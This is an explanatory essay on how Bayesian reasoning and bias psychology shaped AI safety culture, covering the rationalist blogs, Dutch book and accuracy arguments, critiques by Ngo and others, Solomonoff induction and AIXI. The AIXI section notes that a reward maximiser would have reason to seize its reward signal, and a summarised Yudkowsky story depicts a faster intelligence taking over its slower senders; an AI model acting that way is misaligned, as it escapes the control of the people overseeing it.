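# Bayesian reasoning and bias psychology in the culture of AI safety

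## Probability theory, bias research and the blogs that joined them

*Rationality community*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, describes the rationalist community as the network of readers and writers that formed around two blogs, Overcoming Bias (2006) and LessWrong (2009). It lists their shared interests as Bayesian epistemology (how belief should respond to evidence under the rules of probability), cognitive bias and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster). It credits Eliezer Yudkowsky and Scott Alexander with most of the influence on the community. The name is unrelated to the rationalism of Descartes or Leibniz.

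Many early writers on AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm, came from this community or learned to argue on its blogs. From it they learned to attach probabilities to claims and to distrust their own judgment. Both habits go back to academic work decades older than the blogs.

### Two academic sources

A *credence* is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey argued in 1926 that one can measure a person's credences by the bets they would accept, and that credences ought to obey the laws of probability. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently reached much the same view. They reasoned that someone whose credences break these laws would accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and also 0.6 that it will not, and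 will pay 60 cents for a ticket on either outcome that returns $1 if that outcome occurs. A bookmaker sells this person both tickets for $1.20. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the buyer loses 20 cents whether or not it rains.

Leonard Savage, an American statistician, extended the idea in 1954 from belief to choice. He showed that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms behaves as if maximising an expected value, with credences as the weights. The physicist E. T. Jaynes treated probability as an extension of logic to cases where information is incomplete. De Finetti had allowed two people to hold quite different credences on the same evidence so long as each was consistent, but Jaynes thought the same information should lead both to the same number. Yudkowsky learned his probability theory from Jaynes, whose view explains some of the confidence with which the bloggers wrote of *the*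 correct answer.

People who treat probability as a degree of belief call themselves Bayesians, after Bayes' rule for revising such beliefs when evidence arrives. Their traditional opponents, the frequentists, reserve probability for things that happen repeatedly. A later essay, *Bayesian Mindset*, describes the everyday version of the frequentist objection, which is that calling something 20% likely requires data showing that it happens about 20% of the time, or a tested statistical model, and that closing your eyes and picking a number is no substitute. Nobody has such data on whether AI will destroy humanity, which is why this old dispute among statisticians matters to AI safety.

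The other source is a body of experiments that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began around 1970. They asked people to make judgments for which probability theory gives an answer, or at least sets limits, and studied their errors. In a famous 1983 example, they described a woman named Linda as outspoken and concerned with social justice. Most participants thought it more probable that she was a bank teller active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. That cannot be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman and Tversky traced such answers to mental shortcuts, or heuristics, and their research became the heuristics-and-biases programme. A *bias*, in this sense, is a systematic error of judgment, meaning that the mistakes tend in one direction instead of cancelling out.

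Probability theory supplies the standard for reasoning, and the experiments supply a list of ways people fall short of it. The blogs came to depend on a further claim, that a person who studies the standard and memorises the list will reason better. This is a claim about teaching that neither the theory nor the experiments contain, so it needs its own evidence. The blogs also used the word "bias" more freely than the psychologists did. *Overcoming Bias Summaries* (Zahra, 2009), a reader's one-sentence summaries of Yudkowsky's early posts, describes biases simply as obstacles to truth, which covers much that no laboratory has measured.

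### A mailing list and a failed lesson

Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, describes his younger self in *My Wild and Reckless Youth* as a "Traditional Rationalist", devoted to the ordinary precepts of good scientific thinking but ignorant of both Bayes and the work of Tversky and Kahneman. *My Bayesian Enlightenment* (2008) gives a fuller account and opens with a puzzle that he says he remembers only dimly.

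Yudkowsky learned that there was a non-Bayesian kind of statistics when he answered a probability puzzle. A mathematician remarks that she has two children and that at least one is a boy, and the puzzle is to find the chance that both are boys. If boys and girls are equally likely, a quarter of mothers with two children have two boys and half have one of each. A mother of two boys who volunteers such a remark can only mention a boy, but a mother of one of each is equally likely to mention the girl. This halves the weight of the mixed families, so the answer is 1/2. If somebody had asked her "Is at least one a boy?", both kinds of mother would have had to say yes, and the answer would be 1/3. Yudkowsky answered 1/2. Someone told him that this was the Bayesian solution and that orthodox statisticians would say 1/3, because nobody can know how likely she was to say one thing or the other. He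 replied that leaving that probability out amounts to setting it at 1.

At that stage he saw Bayes' rule as one handy tool among many. Then he came across some slides on behavioural economics and wrote to ask their author whether the experiments were real. The author replied with a scan of a 1973 paper by Tversky and Kahneman. An acquaintance, Emil Gilliam, later bought him the standard collection of such research, and he noticed that the psychologists treated Bayes as the "gold standard". Jaynes's *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* finally changed his mind. He read it as a statement of laws, which one may have to approximate because exact calculation takes too much computation, though every approximation loses something.

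By then Yudkowsky had an organisation and an audience. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the first message on his mailing list, SL4, to 6 February 2000, and the incorporation of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to July of that year. Other histories date the list to about 2001. The list dealt with superintelligent machines, transhumanism and threats to human survival. Its name stands for "Shock Level Four", a level on a scale that was supposed to rank people by the technologies that no longer shocked them. Yudkowsky explained in a mailing-list reply that most people instead used the scale for whatever fascinated them.

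Yudkowsky also first tried to teach probability on the list, without much luck. In *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a former participant recalls that Yudkowsky was so frustrated by the participant's inability to do some basic Bayesian reasoning that he wrote a whole guide. This is probably *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes' Theorem*, a web page for "the curious and bewildered". The same participant thought the people on the list were intelligent enough but had no idea how to use their intelligence. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *History of Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky then went largely quiet to work on AI safety directly, made less progress than he wanted, and turned to teaching the reasoning skills he thought such research required. Both accounts are recollections from years later, but they agree with what he wrote in 2009.

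On 4 June 2006, Yudkowsky sent an email titled *Two draft papers*, announcing two chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book the philosopher Nick Bostrom was editing. One chapter introduced bias research to people who think about disasters, and the other set out the danger from AI. Yudkowsky advised anyone who planned to read both to start with the one on bias.

### From Overcoming Bias to Slate Star Codex

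Overcoming Bias opened that November. According to the entry *Eliezer Yudkowsky* on Kris Yotam's wiki, Robin Hanson, an economist known for his work on prediction markets, started the blog, he and Yudkowsky wrote most of it, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute sponsored it. The first contributors also included Bostrom and the economist Justin Wolfers. The blog's theme, according to Bloom's *A brief history of LessWrong* (2019), was how people can come to hold more accurate beliefs despite overconfidence, wishful thinking and other biases. Yudkowsky posted almost daily for two years, going well beyond bias into physics and the philosophy of mind. In late 2008, he and Hanson spent weeks on the blog arguing about how suddenly advanced AI would arrive.

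This drift was one reason for a separate site. Yudkowsky's old posts became the initial content of LessWrong, which launched in a test version on 26 February 2009 and opened to outside contributors in early March. Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog. LessWrong readers could vote on posts and comments and write their own posts, which allowed them to become a community. At its peak, the site had over 15,000 page views a day, according to the LessWrong Wiki.

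Readers called Yudkowsky's posts the Sequences because he had grouped them by theme, to be read in order. In 2015 MIRI published them as an ebook, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, which contains 333 essays from the two blogs, according to its announcement. In an unusually self-critical preface, Yudkowsky writes that his largest mistake was to supply theory without seeing that the hard part was practising this way of thinking. He had also picked grand, abstract problems as his examples and said too much about belief and too little about action. He thought the posts had helped people, though not reliably, but he based this on readers' reports, and nobody had measured the effect.

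The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) was meant to supply the missing practice. It grew out of a 2011 summer camp. Its founders filed the paperwork that July, and it had its present name by May 2012. CFAR developed exercises and taught them mostly in person.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who had written regularly for LessWrong, started his own blog, Slate Star Codex, in February 2013. Other prominent contributors also left, either for blogs where they didn't have to consider whether a topic suited the site or for the growing rationalist community in the San Francisco Bay Area. By 2015, activity on LessWrong had fallen to a fraction of its earlier level, according to the EA Forum's page *LessWrong*. A full-time team relaunched the site in late 2017, and activity recovered. The team took the name Lightcone Infrastructure in 2021. Alexander started a successor blog, Astral Codex Ten,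 in January 2021, according to the page *Rationalist community* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

### Why teach rationality?

Shortly before LessWrong opened, Yudkowsky explained his aims in *And Say No More Of It* (2009). He had spent years trying to launch a movement around the Singularity, the expected transition to smarter-than-human intelligence, but it had not caught on. One of several "ulterior motives" he now admitted to was a simple plan to "produce rationalists" first and then try to recruit some of them. By rationalists he meant people who can "shut up and multiply", which means doing the expected-value arithmetic and accepting the result even when it feels wrong.

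The reasoning behind this works backwards from a finished AI. Nobody should switch on a powerful AI until its makers have finished programming and teaching it to be friendly to human interests. That requires a theory, and developing one requires theorists who are good at mathematics, have absorbed the idea that minds are physical systems, and have steady funding. The funding depends on the project winning wider support. Handing out flyers about rationality contributes to building a friendly AI, though very indirectly.

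*My Bayesian Enlightenment* gives another reason why the theorists would need such demanding standards of thought. Yudkowsky found that other people's plans for a safe AI, and his own earlier ones, rested on the remark "I don't see why this would fail", which describes the speaker's ignorance. He resolved to accept only designs he understood well enough to see that they had to be the way they were, as he thought Jaynes understood probability.

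A commenter named Kennaway disputed the first step of this argument. Kennaway wrote that working out the whole theory before building anything replaces a hard problem with an easy one, and that AI already had a great deal of theory and very few results. Yudkowsky replied that building something to see what happens may suit a web start-up, but not a machine that starts out less intelligent than its makers and becomes more intelligent than they are. Kennaway has turned out to be right about how capable AI would be developed, since engineers arrived at today's language models largely by experiment. But their success does not answer Yudkowsky's point, which was about safety.

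LessWrong banned discussion of AI and the Singularity for its first two months, at Yudkowsky's request. He wanted a general audience, and he thought the subject drained people's enthusiasm for less important topics. He also believed that people can't write well about reasoning while steering every conversation towards a cause. Some readers wanted more separation, and one argued in the comments that the site should split from the Singularity Institute altogether.

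Yudkowsky preferred to invite other causes in, arguing in *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes* that atheists, campaigners for legal marijuana and others would all gain from a more rational public, because it takes "a little more rationality than usual" to see their case. This conveniently assumes that the cause is sound and that better reasoners will support it. If a well-trained reader stays unconvinced about AI, the training then seems to have failed, even though the argument may be at fault.

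Readers took a set of habits from this work. They state a credence where others would say "probably", so that a belief is definite enough to revise, compare with someone else's and weigh in a decision. They score their forecasts to check their *calibration*, which is good if the claims they give 70% come true about 70% of the time. To avoid being misled by a persuasive story, they compare the *inside view*, a forecast from a model of the case at hand, with the *outside view*, a forecast from the record of similar cases. They distrust a strong intuition until they have asked which known bias might have produced it, and they practise *debiasing*, any training or procedure meant to reduce such errors. In an argument, they try to *steelman* their opponents by answering the strongest version of the opposing case they can construct, so that they don't win merely because the other person put it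 badly.

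## Bayes' rule as a standard for belief

Several of these habits rest on one piece of mathematics, a rule for how far a piece of evidence should move a credence. A person's *prior* is their credence in a claim before they take the evidence into account, and their *posterior* is their credence afterwards. If P(H) stands for the credence in a hypothesis H, and P(H | E) for the credence in H on the supposition that the evidence E is true, then Bayes' rule is:

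P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Bayes' rule is undisputed as mathematics. The probability that H and E are both true equals both P(E | H) × P(H) and P(H | E) × P(E). Setting the two products equal and dividing by P(E) gives the rule. Bayesians add that someone who learns E, and nothing else, should adopt P(H | E) as their new credence in H.

### Working through an update

Yudkowsky's web tutorial, *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes' Theorem*, begins with a medical example. Of the women aged forty who attend routine screening, 1% have breast cancer. A mammogram is positive for 80% of the women who have cancer and for 9.6% of those who don't. Yudkowsky reports that when doctors are asked how likely a woman with a positive result is to have cancer, most answer between 70% and 80%.

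The answer is easier to see as a count of people, which psychologists call a frequency format. Out of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer, and 80 of them test positive. Of the 9,900 women without cancer, about 950 also test positive. So 80 of the 1,030 women with a positive result have cancer, or about 7.8%. The doctors were asked for the probability of cancer given a positive result, but their answer is close to the 80% detection rate, which is the probability of a positive result given cancer.

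The same calculation is quicker with odds. A credence of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, here 80% divided by 9.6%, or about 8.3. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 8.3 to 99, again about 7.8%. A second positive test would multiply the odds by 8.3 again, raising the credence to about 41%, but only if the two tests' errors are unrelated. If the same harmless lump would cause a positive result on both, the second test adds little. People make a similar mistake when they count several arguments that share an assumption as separate pieces of evidence.

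### Predicting your own change of mind

Before the test, the woman can work out what her credence would be after each result. She has about a 10% chance of a positive result, which would raise it to 7.8%, and about a 90% chance of a negative one, which would lower it to 0.2%. Weighted by their chances, those two figures average 1%, which is her credence before the test.

This holds for any evidence:

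P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

The first product on the right is the probability that H and E are both true, and the second is the probability that H is true and E is false. Those are the only ways for H to be true, so the two products add up to P(H). Yudkowsky named this "conservation of expected evidence" in a 2007 post and illustrated it with witch trials. Prosecutors took a wicked life as proof of guilt, and a virtuous life as proof too, because witches supposedly pretend to be good. But if one of those observations makes guilt more probable, the other has to make it less probable.

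The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied the principle to AI in 2023, after GPT-4 had alarmed many people who had not worried before. He imagines someone who is 80% confident that GPT-6, then a hypothetical model, will be "scary smart". This person's credence in an AI catastrophe is 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so their overall credence has to be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. But GPT-6 feels remote, and someone who relies on gut feeling may put the two conditional credences at 20% and 10%, which makes the overall credence 18%. When GPT-6 arrives and is scary smart, the danger feels real and they jump to 50%.

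A trader could profit from this person. Suppose they agree in advance to sell, for $30, a ticket that pays $100 if catastrophe occurs, with the sale going ahead only if GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart. The deal looks good to them because they expect to value the ticket at $20 by then, but when the time comes they value it at $50. Carlsmith believes he made this mistake himself. In an earlier report, he put the probability of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the probability that the relevant kind of advanced AI would be developed by then at 65%. These figures implied only about an 8% chance of catastrophe once such systems existed. On reflection, he expected to be much more frightened than that.

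Carlsmith says that you can still sometimes predict which way your mind will change. The woman awaiting her mammogram, for example, can be 90% sure that her credence will fall. He also describes a case, from the researcher Katja Grace, where someone should expect to become more worried about something that probably won't happen. You are in a boat, 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, you will learn this from a sign after one mile. A waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your credence in dying is 8%. Most likely no sign will appear and your credence will rise to 10%. Someone who thinks that AGI (an AI system able to do most intellectual work that people do) is likely but probably survivable is in much the same position.

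The average still limits how far anyone can expect to move. If your credence is p, the chance that it ever rises to x times p can't be more than 1/x, because otherwise that possibility alone would pull the average above p. Carlsmith applies this limit to the philosopher David Thorstad's estimate that the probability of AI catastrophe was one in five million. Anyone with that credence should think they have at most a one in 10,000 chance of ever seeing evidence that raises it above 0.2%. The limit applies equally to pessimists. Someone 99.99% sure of catastrophe should see at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

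Expecting to be more worried later is a reason to be more worried now only if the later credence will be a reasonable response to evidence, and so a better judgment than the current one. A person with a phobia of flying knows that a crash will seem much more likely once they are on the plane, but they shouldn't raise their estimate today because of that. Carlsmith thinks his later judgment will usually be better, since he will have seen a lot more by then. A sceptic could answer that an impressive demonstration is the sort of thing that distorts people's sense of risk.

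### Arguments for obeying the rules

Ramsey and de Finetti's argument from bets, now usually called the Dutch book argument, has four premises:

1. Someone with credence p in a claim regards p dollars as a fair price, whether buying or selling, for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true.
2. If they regard each of several bets as fair, they regard the whole package as fair.
3. If their credences break the laws of probability, some package of such bets loses money however the world turns out.
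4. It is irrational to regard a package that is certain to lose as fair.

The third premise is a theorem, and a companion theorem shows that nobody can build such a package against credences that obey the laws. The philosopher David Lewis extended the argument to changes of mind by showing that a bookmaker who knows someone plans to update by a rule other than Bayes' can profit from the plan. Critics mostly attack the first two premises. People can refuse to bet, and someone who can't afford to lose won't bet at the odds they believe. They also object that losing money is a practical misfortune, which is different from believing something unreasonable. Defenders reply that the bets only expose an existing inconsistency, since the person values the same thing at two different prices.

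In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce defended the laws of probability by appealing to accuracy instead of money. He assumed that credences aim to be close to the truth, that we can measure their distance from it, and that it is irrational to hold one set of credences when another is certain to be closer. The person from the previous section has a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. A common measure of distance from the truth is the sum of the squared errors. If it rains, their errors are 0.4 and 0.6, which gives 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52, and the total is the same if it stays dry. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would score 0.50 in either case, so they are certain to be closer to the truth. Joyce proved that for every set of credences that breaks the laws, there is a set that obeys them and is certain to be closer to the truth.

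The argument depends heavily on how inaccuracy is measured. If one adds up the absolute errors instead of their squares, both sets of credences score exactly 1, so neither counts as more accurate. Defenders of the argument therefore restrict it to proper scoring rules, under which a forecaster does best in expectation by stating the credence they really hold. They then need a reason for this restriction that doesn't already assume that credences should be probabilities.

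Jaynes preferred an argument that the physicist Richard Cox published in 1946. Cox supposed that a single number represents how plausible a claim is, given some information. He also assumed that the plausibility of "not A" depends only on that of A, that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on that of B and that of A given B, and that any two valid ways of working out a plausibility must agree. With some technical conditions, these premises imply that the numbers are probabilities, or become probabilities after a change of scale. In 1999 the computer scientist Joseph Halpern showed that the technical conditions matter by constructing a small system that meets the informal premises but isn't equivalent to probability. For AI risk, the first premise is the most questionable, because someone who knows very little about a subject may have only a wide range in mind, not a single number.

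None of these arguments determines what anyone should believe about the world. A person can satisfy all three and still be 99% confident that the Earth is flat, as long as they give 1% to its not being flat and adjust their other credences to match.

### Where real reasoners get stuck

In the mammogram problem, the prior comes from medical records. With a prior of 0.1%, the same positive test would imply a 0.8% chance of cancer, and with a prior of 10%, a 48% chance. Two people who start far apart will usually converge if they share enough evidence and agree on how to read it, so long as neither started at 0 or 1. For a catastrophe that can happen only once, there is little evidence, and people also disagree about the likelihood ratios. In a comment on Richard Ngo's 2024 post *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, the writer Sarah Constantin pointed out that even on LessWrong people almost never apply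 Bayes' rule literally in a discussion. Her example of a serious attempt was the debate that the company Rootclaim staged on whether COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory. It took a great deal of preparation, and putting numbers on the evidence mainly showed how heavily the conclusion depended on the priors, which were outside the scope of the debate.

The rule also works only on hypotheses that somebody has thought of. If the truth isn't one of them, most of the probability goes to the least bad of the wrong answers. One can add "something else" as a hypothesis, but then one needs to know how probable the evidence would be if none of the others were true. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2007), an authority on Bayesian methods, avoids the difficulty by using these methods only *within* a model. To choose between models, he derives predictions from each and checks how well they fit the data and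 what he already knew, instead of computing the models' probabilities. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis, removes the problem but is impossible to run.

The laws of probability require every logical truth to have a probability of 1, and claims that imply each other to have the same probability. To follow these laws, a person would have to know every logical consequence of their beliefs, an ability philosophers call *logical omniscience*. For example, someone who has never computed the trillionth digit of pi would sensibly assign a 10% probability to it being 7, but the laws allow only 0 or 1 because the definition of pi determines the digit.

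Bayes' rule has no step for noticing what you already had reason to believe, and this affects science as well as arithmetic. In 1915 Einstein found that his new theory of gravity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. This was impressive support for the theory, but the evidence was old, and an ideal Bayesian would have taken it into account as soon as the theory was proposed. Einstein's discovery was about what his theory implied. Carlsmith describes something similar when he writes that he "had the pieces" about AI but had failed to use them at a gut level.

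Even someone with a prior, a full list of hypotheses and perfect logic would run out of time to do the calculations. Specifying credences for every combination of 30 yes-or-no claims takes more than a billion numbers, and each further claim doubles the total. Assuming that many of the claims are independent greatly reduces the total, but the accuracy of the answer then depends on the accuracy of those assumptions.

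### Logical induction

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI published *Logical Induction*, a theory of how to hold reasonable credences in mathematical claims that have not yet been proved or refuted. It modifies the Dutch book argument. It uses an imaginary market in tickets that pay $1 if a given mathematical sentence is true. Every day the market sets a price for each sentence, and the prices serve as credences. Meanwhile a slow, reliable process proves theorems one after another. The traders are computer programs that can use any strategy they can compute reasonably fast.

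Garrabrant and his colleagues weakened the old requirement that no bookmaker, however clever, be able to exploit a set of credences. They required only that no efficient trader be able to make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount, and they described an algorithm that meets this condition. The algorithm works through a list of all efficient traders, gives each a budget, and every day looks for prices at which their combined trades can't make money.

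That condition implies that the prices settle down over time and, in the limit, obey the laws of probability. If no efficient program can find a pattern in the digits of pi, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents for digits far beyond those anyone has calculated, which is the answer a sensible person would give. This improves on a theory that allowed only 0 or 1 for such claims.

However, the guarantees apply only in the long run. On any given date the prices may still be badly inconsistent, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. Garrabrant's theory shows that uncertainty about logic can have a coherent standard of its own, but it is little help to someone who has to make a decision soon.

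### Strong and weak Bayesianism

Gelman routinely uses Bayesian statistics without holding a Bayesian philosophy. In *Against strong bayesianism* (2020), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo distinguishes weak from strong Bayesianism, terms he takes from another blogger. The weak view is that Bayesian methods are very often the right tool in statistics and machine learning. *Strong Bayesianism* holds that Bayesian reasoning is the ideal by which all reasoning, human or artificial, should be judged and understood. Yudkowsky holds something close to the strong view. He has written that Bayesian probability theory will explain both the successes and the failures of whatever approximation people use.

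Ngo's first complaint is about idealisation, and it compares an ideal Bayesian, which has to simulate every possible universe, to Blockhead, a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block. Blockhead consists only of a gigantic lookup table, which Ngo fills with the best response to every sequence of inputs that could arrive within a million years. It would act like a perfect superintelligence for all that time, but nobody would study it to learn about thinking, because it doesn't think.

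One commenter replied sarcastically that we should then also give up thermodynamics, which treats a gas as if it had infinitely many particles. That example is enough to refute a general distrust of limits, but physicists have measured how closely real gases match the ideal. When Ngo asked for comparable evidence about intelligence, the reply cited Bayesian methods in robotics and machine learning, and research suggesting that human intelligence approximates Bayesian inference. Ngo accepted that parts of the brain might work that way, but he thought people as a whole clearly did not, as the bias research shows. He also thought that large neural networks with little theory behind them were beating the Bayesian methods at most of the tasks in robotics and machine learning.

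Ngo makes his other complaint through a dialogue in which Alice, who is literal-minded, tries to follow Bob's advice to be more like an ideal Bayesian. She asks whether she should ignore old evidence, as the ideal does, and whether she should consider every sceptical hypothesis, including evil demons, and work out her credences to many decimal places. She also asks whether she should stop testing hypotheses by making predictions, since an ideal Bayesian gains nothing from predicting in advance. Bob says no each time and appeals to common sense. His remaining advice is to update often, treat degrees of belief as probabilities, start from base rates and get simple calculations right. Ngo agrees with most of this, but he thinks each piece of advice should be judged on its own merits, not given prestige by theorems about a being with unlimited computing power.

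The best reply in the thread compares the Bayesian ideal to a Carnot engine, a theoretical heat engine with the maximum possible efficiency. Writing the equations on the casing of a car engine won't improve it, but a good engine designer knows them. Another commenter was reading the code of a large company's spelling and grammar checker at work when they realised that it was essentially multiplying a prior by the evidence, and that someone had given the two terms different exponents for no good reason. They investigated and found that the team had been testing the program partly on its training data. Fixing that improved the results. This is one person's anecdote, and the rule against testing on training data is common to all of statistics, but the commenter wouldn't have known where to look without the theory.

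These replies defend the ideal as a diagnostic tool, a use that Ngo's dialogue hardly addresses. Ngo conceded in the thread that he hadn't properly rebutted the Yudkowsky line he originally quoted, and he replaced the quote. The dialogue does succeed in arguing against using the ideal as a procedure, since anyone who follows it must judge separately which parts to skip.

### Models instead of propositions

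Ngo (2024) later raised a deeper objection in *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, arguing that Bayesians go wrong at the start by assigning credences to *propositions*, statements that are either true or false, when most useful statements are only roughly true. "The Earth is a sphere" is a good approximation, but it implies that every point on the surface is equally far from the centre, which is false because the Earth has mountains. Ngo would prefer to assess whole models, which can be closer to the truth or further from it without being simply true or false.

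The alignment researcher John Wentworth wrote the highest-rated reply. He argued that if Ngo claims a shop is 500 metres away, the useful question is how large the error is, measured in metres rather than degrees of truth. The same reasoning applies to the Earth's shape. "The Earth is a sphere to within 1%" is true without qualification, and so is the corresponding statement about distances from the centre.

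Ngo also gives a harder case. A friend predicts that humanity will be extinct in 100 years, but has never considered whether that includes a future in which people have uploaded their minds to computers or engineered themselves into another species. Ngo thinks there is therefore no fact about what the friend meant. Wentworth would treat the meaning as one more unknown, about which a Bayesian may stay uncertain even after learning every physical fact. That is mathematically consistent, but it assigns a probability to a question that nothing could ever settle. Anyone who publishes a probability of human extinction has this problem, and can avoid most of it by defining "extinction" first.

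Ngo and Wentworth disagree less than they seem to. Ngo observes that if every physics PhD had contributed even one bit of evidence, enough to rule out half the remaining possibilities, physicists would have unified quantum theory and gravity long ago. They haven't, because the hard part is constructing a theory worth testing. Wentworth accepts that Bayesianism by itself contributes almost nothing to solving such problems, and claims only that it doesn't get in the way. Ngo concludes by treating Bayesianism as a special case, suited to situations where we have already listed all the hypotheses and exactly one is true.

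He also concludes that nobody should be very confident about superintelligence while nobody has a sophisticated model of it. Another commenter, Raymond Douglas, was mostly persuaded about models but didn't see how this followed. Douglas has a point. Ngo shows that a credence based on a deep model can look the same as one based on vague speculation. That is a reason to ask where a number came from, and how confident people should be depends on the answer.

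David Thorstad's *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?* offers a theory of when it is reasonable to fall short of the ideal, which neither of Ngo's posts does. Thorstad argues that our limits affect what it is rational for us to think, just as they affect what it is rational for us to do, since nobody has a duty to lift a five-ton boulder. He rejects a picture other philosophers have used, in which the rational credences are those of an angel in the thinker's head who does all the calculations. He assesses the ways people arrive at beliefs rather than the beliefs themselves, and argues that rules of thumb which ignore some of the evidence are often the rational choice. They save effort, they may be all we can manage, and they sometimes predict better than elaborate methods, which can mistake noise for a pattern. A person who reasons in the best way open to them will sometimes end up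 with credences that break the laws of probability.

That gives Bob better answers. Alice can ignore evil demons because thinking about them takes more effort than it is worth, and she should go on making predictions because people tend to explain things after the fact. Thorstad leans towards the view that there is only one kind of rationality, which takes our limits into account. But he doesn't argue that studying ideals is useless, and his theory is compatible with keeping the Bayesian ideal as a separate standard.

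Every rule of thumb works well in some environments and badly in others, so people need to know how a rule performs on problems like the one at hand. This is easy when interpreting a mammogram, because the exact calculation takes a minute and records already exist to check the answer against. For the question of whether AI will destroy humanity, neither the full calculation nor any shortcut has a track record on similar problems.

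## The ideal Bayesian agent as a model of future AI

People fall short of the Bayesian ideal partly because they have limited time, memory and imagination. Early writers on AI safety expected a superintelligent machine to be far less limited. They reasoned that if Bayes' rule describes the best possible reasoning, and engineers keep improving the way machines reason, then the machines should come to resemble the ideal. Studying the ideal could therefore teach people something about advanced AI before it existed. This approach was attractive in the 2000s, when nobody knew what kind of program such an AI would be.

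### Predicting with Solomonoff induction

The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff worked out an ideal method of prediction in the early 1960s. Bayes' rule needs a list of hypotheses and a prior for each, and Solomonoff supplied both. His hypotheses are all the computer programs that print a sequence of 0s and 1s, which can encode any kind of data. Each extra bit of length halves a program's prior weight, so simple hypotheses start with an advantage. The total weight behind some data x is:

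M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over every program p whose output begins with x

Here ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits. To predict the next digit, one compares the weight of the programs that continue x with a 0 to the weight of those that continue it with a 1.

Suppose there were only three programs. One has 4 bits and prints 0 forever, so its weight is 1/16. Another has 5 bits and prints 01 over and over, so its weight is 1/32. The last has 9 bits and prints 0101 followed by endless 1s, so its weight is 1/512. Before any data arrive, their shares are about 65%, 33% and 2%. If the data begin 01, this rules out the all-zeros program, and the repeating program's share rises to about 94%. If the next two digits are also 01, the shares stay the same, since both remaining programs print 0101. For the fifth digit, the method gives a 94% probability to 0 and 6% to 1.

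If a 1,000-bit program generates the data, the method is also guaranteed to give the correct next digit a probability below one half at most 1,000 times, however long the sequence is. Each such error eliminates programs holding more than half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at 1 or less and can't fall below the true program's own weight of 2^(−1000), so it can't be halved more than 1,000 times.

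The method assumes that some computer program could produce the data. Program lengths also depend on the programming language. A translator between two languages has a fixed length, so changing the language alters every program's length by only a limited amount. The choice of language can determine the answer when there is very little data, but it stops mattering once there is enough. No computer can run the method, because some programs run forever without printing another digit and, as Alan Turing proved, no general procedure can identify them all.

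### Choosing with AIXI

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter combined Solomonoff's method with a rule for choosing actions and called the result AIXI. At each step the agent takes an action a, then receives an observation o and a numerical reward r. If m is the last step, AIXI chooses its action at step t by this rule:

a_t = argmax_{a_t} Σ_{o_t, r_t} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m, r_m} (r_t + … + r_m) Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q))

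The final sum covers every program q that would respond to the actions a_1 to a_m with exactly those observations and rewards. These programs are AIXI's hypotheses about its environment. The rule multiplies the total reward in each possible future by the weight of the programs that predict it, adds up the results, and picks the action with the highest total. The alternating sums and maximums mean that AIXI assumes it will choose the best action at each later step, using what it has learned by then.

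Suppose that only two programs still fit AIXI's experience, the first with 80% of the weight and the second with 20%, and that AIXI can make one last pull, on either the left or the right lever. Under the first program, the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives 0. Under the second, the left lever gives 0 and the right lever gives 5. The expected reward is 0.8 for the left lever and 1.0 for the right, so AIXI pulls the right lever, although it will probably get nothing.

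AIXI inherits Solomonoff's assumptions and adds some of its own. All its hypotheses are computable and AIXI isn't, so none of them can contain an accurate description of AIXI. It therefore can't properly consider that it might be, like any real AI, a machine in the world that someone could damage, copy or rewrite. It also maximises the reward signal, whatever its designers meant the signal to stand for, so it would have a reason to take control of the signal if it could. The choice of programming language matters more than it does in Solomonoff induction. A bad prior gets corrected if data keep arriving regardless of what the system does, but AIXI's actions determine which data it sees. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that, with some badly chosen languages, AIXI is so sure that any departure from a fixed routine will end all reward that it never tries one.

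### What a falling apple reveals

The ideal led people to expect that a superintelligence would need very little data. Yudkowsky argued this in his short story *That Alien Message* (2008). On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to flicker in a pattern that encodes a picture, one bit per second. The picture has about four million bits, and the next one arrives ten years later. After a few pictures, physicists have inferred the physics of the senders' universe. The senders turn out to be slow and rather stupid, and humanity eventually takes over their world before they notice.

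Yudkowsky argued that even Einstein made very poor use of his evidence. A Bayesian superintelligence watching through a webcam, he wrote, "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. It might do so from a single frame that showed a bent blade of grass. He used Solomonoff induction as his standard of comparison, under which one bit of data can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. He doubted that even a superintelligence would come close to this limit and said he would bet against it, though not at extreme odds.

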